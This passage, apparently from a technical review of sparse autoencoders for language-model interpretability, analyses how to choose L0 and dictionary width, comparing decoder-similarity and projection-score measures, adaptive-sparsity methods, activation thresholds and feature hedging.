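The theorem explains why $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises when L0 is too low, but not why it rises when L0 is too high. The following argument, which is not from the paper, suggests a reason. Suppose there are as many latents as features, the SAE has no bias, and it rebuilds each feature exactly when that feature occurs alone. Each feature is then a sum of latent directions with weights that are never negative:

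$$f_\ell = \sum_i a_{i\ell}\, w_i, \qquad a_{i\ell} \ge 0$$

If the latents are at right angles, the dot product of two features is

$$f_\ell \cdot f_m = \sum_i a_{i\ell}\, a_{im}$$

This sum must be zero because the features are at right angles too. None of its terms is negative, so every term is zero, and so no latent helps to rebuild two different features. With as many latents as features, each feature has exactly one latent, so the dictionary is correct.

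Among dictionaries that rebuild such data exactly, only the correct one has a $c_{\text{dec}}$ of zero. When L0 is too high, the mixed pair $f_1 - \varepsilon f_2$ and $f_2 - \varepsilon f_1$ can also rebuild both features exactly, but its cosine similarity is about -0.38 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The pair $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ has a similarity of zero but would need a negative activation to rebuild $f_2$. A low $c_{\text{dec}}$ is therefore much stronger evidence that the dictionary is correct when the reconstruction error is also close to zero. On language models the error is never close to zero, and the latents outnumber the dimensions, so their decoder directions cannot all be at right angles.

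### The measure in the first version

When the paper first appeared in August 2025, its main measure was a different one, the $n$th decoder projection score, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ was an alternative in an appendix. The projection score uses activations as well as the decoder. For an activation $x$ and latent $i$, the projection is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}})$$

With $b$ inputs and $h$ latents, there are $bh$ projections. The researcher sorts them from largest to smallest, and the score is the value at position $n \cdot b$, where $n$ should be well above any plausible L0 but below $h/2$. The score then comes from latents that should be inactive, and in a monosemantic dictionary their projections should be close to zero. If latents contain parts of many features, the projections are more spread out, so the score is larger.

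On the fifty-feature data, the score was lowest at an L0 of 11 for both $n = 12$ and $n = 18$, although the curve was nearly flat just above 11. On language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got the best results with $n$ near $h/2$, or 16,000 for SAEs with 32,768 latents. The original reasoning no longer applies very well at this setting, because the score is almost the median, with about 48.8% of projections above it. On a bell curve centered at zero, the score would be only 0.03 standard deviations above the center, compared with 0.71 for $n = 12$ and fifty latents. A slight shift of the whole curve could therefore change the score more than a large change in spread.

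Computing $c_{\text{dec}}$ doesn't require choosing $n$ or collecting a sample of activations. In the first version of their paper, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had no strong reason to prefer either measure and recommended trying both. They focused on the projection score because the distribution of projections gave them more to interpret.

### Results on language models

The language-model experiments use SAEs with 32,768 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, on the Pile, a large public text collection. They compared each measure with sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier detects a labelled concept using only $k$ latents. The benchmark has more than 100 such tasks. The table gives their results for the projection score at $n = 16{,}000$.

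| Model and layer | Activation rule | Training tokens | Projection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | 500 million | Elbow near 200, then a long shallow stretch that contains the minimum |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | 500 million | Clear minimum, with the elbow near 200 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | 1 billion | Minimum at 200 to 250 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 1 billion | Minimum at 200 to 250, with little rise at higher L0 |

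In each case, sparse probing worked best near the elbow. The curves for $c_{\text{dec}}$ were similar. At layer 5 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ reached its minimum at about the same L0 as the projection score or slightly below it. At layer 12, the minimum came at a slightly lower L0 for BatchTopK than for JumpReLU. There, $c_{\text{dec}}$ agreed better with probing that uses one latent, while the projection score agreed better with probing that uses sixteen. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know whether this difference means anything. The current version of the paper adds a sweep of BatchTopK SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma to extend the analysis to later layers. Sweeping every layer would have taken too much compute.

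The estimate of 200 to 250 for layer 12 first came from the projection score. For BatchTopK, the score had its minimum in this range for every $n$ tested, so the choice of $n$ does not explain the estimate. For JumpReLU, the score had a clear minimum there only at $n = 16{,}000$. JumpReLU SAEs also did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at sparse probing when L0 was high. An L0 well above 250 therefore seems to harm JumpReLU SAEs less, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold.

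At layer 5, no choice of $n$ gave a clear minimum at the elbow. A researcher who took the lowest point would pick a higher L0 than one who looked for the elbow. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give no formula for locating the elbow, and where a curve seems to bend depends partly on how one draws the axes. They recommend the projection score mainly for avoiding an L0 that is clearly too low, because the score rose sharply at low L0 in every sweep but did not always rise at high L0.

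The elbow is near 200 in two different models and at different depths of one of them, which is also odd because the number of features active at once could well differ between these layers. All the SAEs had the same width, and the activations have similar numbers of dimensions (2,304 in Gemma and 2,048 in Llama), so the elbow might depend on the width or the training procedure as much as on the model. A sweep over L0 at a single width can't separate these explanations.

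### Histograms of the projections

In the layer 12 projection plots described earlier, the peak around zero was narrowest at an L0 of 750, where a second group of large projections also appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret the narrow peak as latents that have become more monosemantic, and the second group as latents that have started to mix features.

Simple geometry may account for part of this. If a dictionary's directions are spread evenly over the space, the mean squared projection of an activation is

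$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h} z_i^2 = \frac{\|x - b_{\text{dec}}\|^2}{d}$$

The right side does not depend on the latents' directions, so the peak around zero can become narrower only if other projections become larger. This relation holds only roughly because trained dictionaries are not perfectly even. The second group may also consist largely of active latents, which normally have large projections. At an L0 of 750, about 2.3% of the latents are active on each input, compared with 0.6% at an L0 of 200. Plotting active and inactive latents separately would show how much of the second group comes from mixing them.

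### How low is a low value?

A dictionary that has learned nothing can also have a low $c_{\text{dec}}$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a paper that introduces a large synthetic benchmark, give the distribution of similarities between random directions. In $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(d-1)/2$. The cosine itself therefore has a mean of zero and a variance of $1/d$, and its average absolute value is about

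$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

For Gemma-2-2B, with $d = 2{,}304$, this is 0.0166. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so a random dictionary of that size would have almost exactly this value.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies numerical summaries of satellite data, includes a baseline SAE whose decoder directions are random and fixed, so only the encoder and threshold are trained. Such an SAE would have the same $c_{\text{dec}}$ at every L0. A value of $c_{\text{dec}}$ is therefore informative only when compared with the values for the other SAEs in a sweep and for random directions.

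The theorem compares a mixed dictionary with one whose $c_{\text{dec}}$ is zero, but when features overlap at random, even an unmixed dictionary has a nonzero $c_{\text{dec}}$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that systematic mixing typically outweighs this noise. The table roughly estimates how strong the mixing must be to outweigh it, assuming that every latent has the same cosine $\gamma$ with a single shared feature.

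| Cosine $\gamma$ with the shared feature | $c_{\text{dec}}$, features at right angles | $c_{\text{dec}}$, random overlaps in 2,304 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0166 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0167 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0185 |
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0255 |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0404 |

The shared component adds $\gamma^2$ to each pair's similarity, while the random similarities have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.021, so the shared component is larger only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.14. If every latent in the dictionary had a cosine of 0.05 with the same feature, $c_{\text{dec}}$ would rise by less than 1%.

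Mixing is even harder to detect when it involves many features. Suppose that half of each latent's squared length comes from a random mixture of shared features. By a similar calculation, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is about 0.042 if the mixture draws on 100 features, but only about 0.019 if it draws on 1,000. If it draws evenly on all 2,304 dimensions, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is the same as for random directions. The measure therefore responds mostly to mixing of a few features that many latents share. These are probably the model's most frequent features. The latents for the most frequent features were also the worst affected in the fifty-feature experiment at an L0 of 5.

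A value below the random level is no proof of a good dictionary either. Since no cosine exceeds 1, the average absolute cosine is at least as large as the average squared cosine, which has a known lower bound when $h$ is greater than $d$:

$$c_{\text{dec}} \;\ge\; \frac{h-d}{d\,(h-1)}$$

For 32,768 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the bound is 0.0004, about forty times lower than the random level. A dictionary that repeats each of 2,304 orthogonal directions about fourteen times comes very close to this bound, because almost all pairs of latents then have a similarity of zero. The repeated directions could even be the individual neurons, which SAEs are meant to improve on. Nothing suggests that training produces such a dictionary, but because one is possible, minimizing $c_{\text{dec}}$ directly would be a mistake.

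Dead latents can also distort the measure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's code averages over the whole decoder, including latents that never fire. In the JumpReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B mentioned earlier, where only 22% of latents were alive, pairs of live latents would make up less than 5% of all pairs. If the share of dead latents changes with L0, $c_{\text{dec}}$ may change even when the live latents mix features no more than before. Leaving out dead latents would be an easy correction.

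### Causes of similarity other than a wrong L0

Latents may also point in similar directions because of how the model represents some concepts. A concept may occupy a curved surface in activation space, called a feature manifold, and an SAE may cover the surface with many neighboring latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for this in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B by comparing each latent with its nearest neighbor in the dictionary. The similarities were substantially higher than for random directions, though few were extremely high. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor.

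Such small numbers of near-copies hardly affect an average over 537 million pairs, but larger groups could. If 1,000 latents covered one manifold with an average pairwise similarity of 0.5, $c_{\text{dec}}$ would rise by about 0.0004. That is more than the rise in the table when all 32,768 latents have a cosine of 0.05 with one feature. If the number of latents covering a manifold varies with the SAE's L0, the curve will change for reasons that have little to do with mixing.

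### What the decoder leaves out

The decoder determines what a latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires, but the encoder and the activation rule determine when it fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent's decoder direction can match its feature's direction exactly while the latent almost never fires for that feature, because other latents have higher activations and fill the $k$ active places. $c_{\text{dec}}$ would not reveal this problem.

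*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) provides an extreme case. It damages SAEs to check whether their benchmark scores get worse. One of its controls shuffles the decoder directions among the latents of a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 25, so each latent fires on the same inputs as before but writes a different latent's direction. The set of directions has not changed, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ stays exactly the same. The projection score would not change either, because it uses the same directions and the decoder bias but not the encoder.

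Latents with similar directions also do not necessarily fire on similar inputs. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares latents from different SAEs and proves that the similarity of their directions and the similarity of their activations can vary independently, even when both SAEs reconstruct their inputs exactly. The same can happen within a single SAE. In the seven-latent dictionary, the latents' directions overlap heavily, but no two latents ever fire on the same input. These objections matter more when a researcher uses $c_{\text{dec}}$ to compare different SAE designs than in a sweep where the SAEs differ only in L0 and train normally.

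### Adjusting L0 during training

A sweep requires many trained SAEs, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to find the minimum within a single training run. The first version of the procedure used the projection score, and the current one uses $c_{\text{dec}}$. It works as follows:

1. Start with an L0 that is too high, because an SAE may never recover from one that is too low.
2. Change L0 by an amount $\delta$ and train for 100 steps.
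3. Average $c_{\text{dec}}$ over the last 10 steps to reduce noise, and divide its change since the previous evaluation by $\delta$. The result estimates the slope of the curve.
4. Adjust the slope by a tenth of its own size, to encourage L0 to keep falling where the curve is nearly flat.
5. Pass the slope to Adam, a standard optimizer, which chooses the next L0. Then repeat from step 2.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suggest optional limits. They clip the slope to between -1 and 1. They set a minimum for $\delta$, between 0 and 1, because dividing by a tiny change would make the estimate unstable, and a maximum, between 1 and 5, to keep L0 from moving too fast.

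The adjustment in step 4 appears to have the wrong sign in the paper. The formula is

$$\frac{dm_b}{dL_0} = \frac{dm}{dL_0} - b\,\left|\frac{dm}{dL_0}\right|, \qquad b = 0.1$$

where $m$ is the measure. This makes the slope more negative. But Adam moves a setting in the opposite direction to its slope, so a more negative slope pushes L0 up. To push L0 down, the formula should add the second term. The adjustment also shrinks with the slope, so on a perfectly flat stretch it would do nothing. It works there only because noise keeps the estimated slope from being exactly zero.

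Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that the procedure works very well on synthetic data, but it needs a lot of tuning on language models. The starting L0, the size of the adjustment, Adam's learning rate and the limits on $\delta$ all have a large effect on how fast and how far L0 moves. The curve is shallow around the correct L0, so L0 can easily fall past it. The decoder also takes many training steps to respond to a new L0, so the slope after 100 steps partly reflects earlier changes, and probably also the ordinary progress of training. To check whether the tuning has succeeded, a researcher would already need to know the right L0, most likely from the kind of sweep that the procedure is supposed to replace.

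In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso solve the easier problem of training an SAE to reach a chosen L0. Their controller raises the sparsity penalty when L0 is above the target and lowers it when L0 is below, with much smaller adjustments once L0 is moving toward the target. This works reliably enough to compare different kinds of SAE, but the researcher still has to choose the target.

### Later uses

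The benchmark, with 16,384 features and a true L0 of 34, would be a harder test of $c_{\text{dec}}$ than the fifty-feature data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train SAEs on it at L0s from 15 to 45 but report no results for $c_{\text{dec}}$. The results would also be harder to interpret, because these SAEs have only 4,096 latents and the best L0 for them may not be 34. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use an L0 of 25 in several of their other experiments because it seemed to suit most kinds of SAE.

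No other group appears to have published a replication of the $c_{\text{dec}}$ sweep. The closest later use is in particle physics. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on a model that reconstructs neutrino directions from detector signals. They included decoder redundancy among six diagnostics for choosing the settings, but chose $k = 16$ over 8 and 32 by weighing accuracy against sparsity. With $k = 8$, the SAE was less accurate and used its latents less fully, while $k = 32$ made the code denser for only a marginal gain in reconstruction. Three values would be too few to locate a minimum or an elbow anyway.

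## Should every input and every latent share one L0?

Probably not. Inputs differ in how many features they contain, and latents differ in how large a value should count as a sign that their feature is present. L0 is an average that hides both differences. Picture a table with a row for each of $N$ inputs and a column for each latent, where the entry $s_{ni}$ is 1 if latent $i$ fires on input $n$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

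$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \sum_i s_{ni} = \sum_i q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the fraction of inputs on which latent $i$ fires. L0 is both the average row total and the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. An SAE can therefore have exactly the true L0 while it activates too many latents on some inputs and too few on others, or while some latents fire too often and others too rarely.

### Inputs with more or fewer features

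TopK does not account for the first difference. In the earlier example of five independent features, $k$ equals the true L0 of 2, but some inputs contain three or more features. A TopK SAE therefore has to miss about 21% of all feature occurrences, and these misses push its latents to mix features.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) argues that data often lie on several surfaces of different complexity, and that an encoder should use more latents for inputs from the more complex ones. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument using local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the data vary around a given point. But this dimension does not count every feature, because a feature that is either absent or present at one fixed strength cannot vary continuously and so adds nothing to it.

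### Matching the norm

Most methods that vary the number of active latents still need a researcher to set the average. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes the exception, a rule called approximate feature activation (AFA) that uses the norm (length) of each activation to decide how many latents to keep.

Suppose an activation $z$ is a sum of feature directions $d_i$ of length 1, with strengths $f_i$. Its squared norm is

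$$\|z\|^2 = \sum_i f_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i f_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

If the directions are at right angles, the second sum is zero, and the squared strengths add up to the squared norm of the activation. Nobody knows the strengths, but anyone can measure the norm. The rule therefore works as follows for each input:

1. Subtract a learned offset from the activation and compute the norm of the result. This is the target.
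2. Compute every latent's value with the encoder, and multiply it by the length of the latent's decoder direction.
3. Sort the latents from largest to smallest, and add up their squares one at a time.
4. Stop at the number of latents for which the square root of the sum is closest to the target.

For example, suppose the target is 5 and the five largest values are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1.

| Latents kept | Sum of squares | Square root |
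|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 4.47 |
| 3 | 24 | 4.90 |
| 4 | 25 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 26 | 5.10 |

The rule keeps four latents, and would keep more on an input with a larger norm or smaller values. Lee and colleagues also add the term $(\|f\| - \|z\|)^2$ to the training loss to penalize any remaining difference between the two norms.

The norm alone does not determine the number of features, since a norm of 5 could come from one feature of strength 5 or from 25 features of strength 1. Lee and colleagues prove that the squared norm approximates the number of features if every feature has strength 1. In general, the rule has to take the strengths from the SAE's encoder, so its estimate is only as good as the SAE.

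### The error from overlapping directions

In superposition, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so the second sum is not zero. Take two features with strengths 4 and 3. If they are at right angles, the squared norm is 25, and the rule keeps both. If their cosine similarity is 0.2, the squared norm rises to 29.8, and the rule would add five unnecessary latents of value 1 to reach it. If the similarity is -0.2, the squared norm falls to 20.2, and the rule keeps only the stronger feature.

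Lee and colleagues bound this error. If no two of the $h$ directions have an absolute cosine above $\varepsilon$, then

$$\frac{\|z\|^2}{1 + \varepsilon(h-1)} \;\le\; \|f\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|z\|^2}{1 - \varepsilon(h-1)}$$

where the upper limit holds only if $\varepsilon(h-1)$ is below 1. For the SAEs they train on GPT-2, this condition cannot hold. With 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.035, which makes $\varepsilon(h-1)$ at least 429. The theorem then allows the sum of squared strengths to be anything from 1/430 of the squared norm upward. Only active latents contribute to the sum, so one can replace $h$ with the number of active latents, but even then the upper limit exists only for inputs with at most 29 of them.

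The typical error can be much smaller than the worst case. The following estimate is not from the paper. If 100 features of strength 1 have random directions in 768 dimensions, their overlaps mostly cancel, and the squared norm is usually within about 5 of 100. Systematic overlap can cause a much larger error. If the features that occur together have an average cosine of 0.01, the squared norm is 199, almost twice the number of features. This is plausible because related features such as "bird" and "animal" may have similar directions and often occur together.

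### Results on GPT-2

Lee and colleagues trained SAEs with their rule on layers 6, 7 and 8 of GPT-2 and compared them with TopK and BatchTopK. The table gives some of their results for layer 6, where "weight" means the weight of the extra loss term.

| SAE | L0 | Normalized error |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 32$ | 32 | 0.0649 |
| TopK, $k = 256$ | 256 | 0.0264 |
| TopK, $k = 1{,}024$ | 1,023 | 0.000174 |
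| BatchTopK, $k = 1{,}024$ | 1,024 | 0.000165 |
| Norm matching, weight 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.000185 |
| Norm matching, weight 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.000164 |
| Norm matching, weight 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.0291 |
| Norm matching, weight 1/128 | 315 | 0.132 |

They report that norm matching had the lowest error of all the SAEs at layers 6 and 8. But at layer 6 its advantage over BatchTopK was negligible, and it used twice as many active latents. Both SAEs also had more active latents than the layer has dimensions, so their low error is weak evidence of a good dictionary. Norm matching did badly in the more usual L0 range. At an L0 of 315, its error was twice that of TopK with only 32 active latents.

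The paper presents the method as a way to avoid tuning $k$, but the weight of the extra loss term has to be tuned instead. Lowering that weight from 1/16 to 1/128 reduces L0 at layer 6 from 2,344 to 315, even though the rule picks latents to match the same norms in both cases. Lee and colleagues chose 1/32 because researchers often use it for auxiliary losses, and they write that they cannot explain why other weights do worse. At layer 8, however, a weight of 1/24 gave the lowest error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also object that the method adds a setting to tune, and they say the resulting L0 is much higher than most researchers consider practical.

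One likely reason for the high L0 is that the rule selects latents to account for the whole activation, including any part that the dictionary cannot explain. Suppose the squared norm is 100 and the latents for the features that are present supply 90. If the remaining latents have values around 0.1, each adds 0.01 to the sum, so the rule must select about 1,000 of them to supply the last 10.

Comparing the two norms may be more useful as a check on existing SAEs. Lee and colleagues did this for published SAEs on GPT-2 and Gemma 2, using 1,000 text sequences. If the norm of the latent values is too large, this suggests that the latents are too active for that input, and if it is too small, that they are not active enough. The mismatch between the norms followed roughly the same trend across layers as the reconstruction error, but the layers with the best and worst SAEs differed between the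 two measures.

### Spending a fixed budget

The other methods divide a total number of active latents among the inputs. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) describes activation rules as ways to place $M$ ones in a table with a row for each token in a batch and a column for each latent. TopK puts the same number in every row. Mutual Choice puts them wherever the values are largest. This is nearly the same rule as BatchTopK, which another group developed at the same time. Feature Choice fixes the number in each column, so each latent fires on a set number of tokens per batch.

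The researcher sets the average number of active latents per token, so Mutual Choice does not estimate how many features a token contains. It allocates active latents well for reconstruction, since leaving out a latent with a large value usually adds more error than leaving out one with a small value. On GPT-2, it preserved more of the language model's accuracy than TopK did at the same L0.

Ayonrinde's SAE can use far more latents on a token than it needs. GPT-2's activation for the marker that opens a text is always the same, so a single latent could reconstruct it, but the SAE uses about ten. That is fewer than it uses for other tokens, though the number clearly depends on more than what the input requires.

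Feature Choice needs a firing frequency for every latent. Ayonrinde found that in published SAEs, the frequencies roughly follow a Zipf curve, as word frequencies do. The latent of rank $i$ gets a share of the budget proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha$ about 1 and $\beta$ about 6.8 for GPT-2. The most frequent latent then fires about 14 times as often as the one ranked hundredth. Equal frequencies worked much worse, and Feature Choice left no latents dead. But it does not estimate true frequencies either. The researcher still sets the budget, and fits the curve to earlier SAEs or searches for settings that work. If the earlier SAEs had the wrong L0, their frequencies may be wrong too.

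Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, set the number for each input by how complex its text is. They had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, rate texts from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. They then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation at the last token. For Pythia-70m, the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. If $c$ is the predicted complexity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the number of active latents is

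$$k = 20 + \frac{300}{1 + e^{-s(c - 0.5)}}$$

where $s$ controls how steeply $k$ rises. A text halfway up the scale always gets 170 latents, simply because 170 is halfway between the limits of 20 and 320 that Yao and colleagues chose. With limits of 10 and 160, it would get 85. The method therefore doesn't count features. It also assumes that a complex text has more features active at its last token, though a difficult paragraph can end in an ordinary full stop. Yao and colleagues report lower reconstruction error than seven other kinds of SAE at similar L0, which shows that their allocation is useful, not that the numbers are right.

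SoftSAE learns the allocation from reconstruction instead of from ratings. A small network reads the activation and outputs a number $\hat{k}$ between zero and a maximum. During training, a smooth version of TopK gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to $\hat{k}$. Because the weights change smoothly with $\hat{k}$, training can adjust the small network. A final phase freezes this network and switches to ordinary TopK, since otherwise the SAE could pass information through latents with tiny weights. The loss includes the penalty

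$$S = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(1 + e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}] - k)}\big)$$

where $k$ is a target that the researcher sets and $\beta$ controls how sharply the penalty rises near it. Well below the target, additional latents cost almost nothing, and above it they cost more. Since more latents lower the error, the average should end up near the target, and it does. On image activations from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, targets of 60, 140 and 260 gave L0s of about 63, 149 and 268. The researcher chooses the average, and the network learns only which inputs should be above or below it.

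The learned differences are mostly sensible. Images of one bird on a plain background get a low $\hat{k}$, while crowded scenes and images with writing get a high one. When Stępień and colleagues simplified complex images, blurring parts or filling them in with background lowered $\hat{k}$ more than covering them with black rectangles. They suggest that the network treats the rectangles' sharp edges as information. CLIP may also represent those edges, in which case it is appropriate to allow latents for them.

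Stępień and colleagues criticize BatchTopK because several large activations may reflect redundancy or noise instead of separate concepts. But their own method, SoftSAE, did not reconstruct better. On Gemma-2-2B with a target L0 of 80, SoftSAE explained 87.4% of the variance at an L0 of 74, while BatchTopK explained 88.2% at an L0 of 76. SoftSAE had less feature absorption there, at 9% compared with 12%.

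### Why JumpReLU settles near the true L0

Besides differences between inputs, JumpReLU allows for differences between latents, because each latent has its own threshold. In the fifty-feature data, L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso credit this plateau to the training method, developed at Anthropic, which lets the rest of the SAE adjust to the thresholds.

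The data probably help as well, though this explanation is not from their paper. If the dictionary is correct and the features are at right angles, a latent's value is close to its feature's usual strength when the feature is present and zero when it is absent. Setting a latent with value $m$ to zero adds $m^2$ to the error and lowers the sparsity penalty by about its weight, $\lambda_s$. If nearly all strengths are above 0.5, any weight below 0.25 leaves nearly all present features active, so L0 hardly changes.

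This kind of plateau depends on a gap between the values for present and absent features. In a language model, superposition can fill that gap. Shi and colleagues explain that reading along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features that are present. Features that are often only weakly present would also fill the gap. A plateau in L0 on a real model would therefore be evidence that the model has a natural L0.

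Learned thresholds can also miss the intended L0. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a JumpReLU SAE with a loss term that pulls L0 toward 256 and with noise applied to the latents' values before the thresholds. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203, because the noise pushed values below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At another level, L0 was 30% above the target. These results are a reason not to treat the L0 that thresholds reach as a measurement of the model, though they do not contradict the plateau, since this SAE had a set target and artificial noise.

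### Too high and too low at once

BatchTopK in effect uses one threshold for all latents. Suppose one feature has a strength of 10 and its latent picks up interference of up to 3 from other features. A second feature has a strength of 2, and its latent picks up interference of up to 0.5.

| Shared threshold | Latent for the strong feature | Latent for the weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Correct | Never fires |
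| 2.5 | Sometimes fires on interference | Never fires |
| 1 | Often fires on interference | Correct |

No shared threshold works for both latents. At 2.5, for example, the SAE is too dense for one and too sparse for the other. Separate thresholds of 4 and 1 solve the problem. Ayonrinde likewise notes that JumpReLU does not need to compare values across latents with different natural scales.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this happens in their BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2B. The histogram of its projections is weak evidence by itself, because the second group of large values may come mostly from latents that should be active.

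The better sparse probing results of JumpReLU SAEs at a high L0 add some support. Their thresholds also varied more across latents as L0 increased, as expected if different latents need different cutoffs. Their average threshold rose too, even though a higher threshold alone would make latents fire less. The encoder biases also rose, which at least partly offset the higher threshold, because a latent fires when its input plus its encoder bias exceeds the threshold.

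A shared threshold is less rigid than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest, because learning a lower encoder bias can raise a BatchTopK latent's own cutoff. In the example, with a shared threshold of 1, the latent for the strong feature could multiply its input by 1.29 and subtract 2.86. Interference of 3 would then only just reach the threshold, and a strength of 10 would still give a value of 10. But other strengths would come out wrong, with a strength of 6 giving a value of about 4.9. JumpReLU can raise a threshold without distorting the values above it.

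Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that encoder biases vary much more in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU SAEs, which fits this account. They attribute the difference to training, because in BatchTopK no gradient reaches the threshold directly. Their comparison cannot separate the two explanations, since the SAEs differ in both their thresholds and their training losses. A cleaner test would train a BatchTopK SAE on synthetic features of very different strengths, then give each latent its own threshold without changing anything else. If the shared threshold is the problem, the latents should then fire more accurately at the same L0.

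## Is there a right number of latents?

For synthetic data, the right number of latents is one per feature. Nobody has found a right number for a language model, and one may not exist. A dictionary that is too narrow mixes features, which is a reason to add latents, but researchers have no comparable reason to stop at a particular width. The proposed rules for choosing width depend on the compute budget, the sparsity penalty, or the frequency of the rarest features, which is unknown.

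### How a narrow dictionary mixes features

In feature hedging, a feature has no latent of its own, and the latents for correlated features include part of its direction. This mixing has much the same cause as the mixing at a low L0, but raising L0 does not help, since the dictionary has no latent for the feature.

Chanin and colleagues analyze the simplest case, in which an SAE has one latent and the data have two features at right angles, both of strength 1. Feature $f_2$ occurs only together with $f_1$. An input contains $f_1$ alone with probability $p_1$, both features with probability $p_{12}$, and otherwise nothing. The SAE is tied and has no biases. Let the latent point at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ toward $f_2$:

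$$w = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$$

The squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ when $f_1$ occurs alone and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ when both features occur, so the expected error is

$$E(\theta) = p_1 \sin^2\theta + p_{12}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

At the correct direction, $\theta = 0$, the slope of this function is $-2p_{12}$. It is negative whenever the two features ever occur together, so a small tilt toward $f_2$ always helps. The minimum is where

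$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_{12}}{p_1}$$

The table applies this to the two cases where Chanin and colleagues plot the loss. At 45 degrees, the latent would be an equal mixture of the two features.

| Inputs | Error of the correct latent | Lowest error | Best angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ alone 30%, both 10% | 0.100 | 0.070 | 17° |
| $f_1$ alone 10%, both 30% | 0.300 | 0.046 | 40° |

A sparsity penalty does not remove the problem. Chanin and colleagues found the same minimum with and without a penalty of weight 0.1. This penalty shifts the best angle toward more mixing, but by less than 0.2 degrees according to the formula.

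The formula also agrees with their trained SAE. It gives a ratio of 0.24 for the nested run described earlier, in which the latent's component of $f_2$ was about a quarter as large as its component of $f_1$.

### Hedging in language models

Chanin and colleagues turn their test for language models, which adds 64 latents to a trained SAE, into a score. As a control, they continue training the original SAE on the same text without the new latents. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two versions of old latent $i$, the hedging degree for $L$ old latents is

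$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|\text{Proj}_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|\text{Proj}_{\text{random}}\,\delta_i\|\Big)$$

The first term is the part of the difference along the new latents' directions. The second is the part along 64 random directions, which corrects for noise.

Among SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far higher in those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even the widest had some. Hedging varied little between layers. BatchTopK SAEs had more hedging than SAEs with a penalty on the latents' values, perhaps because such a penalty discourages positive mixing, as it did in the single-latent experiments.

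In one case they added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent fired on web page code that links to style sheets. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to style sheets and other kinds of file. The theory predicts hedging in nested pairs like this.

The measurements may exaggerate how much hedging a wider dictionary removes. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half, but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. The next 64 features a dictionary would learn are also likely to be common if it is narrow and rare if it is wide. A latent in a wide dictionary that contained tiny amounts of thousands of rare features would therefore score low for hedging. At a width of 8,192, the measured hedging kept rising until Chanin and colleagues had added about 250 latents, so adding 64 misses some of it.

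### The best L0 depends on width

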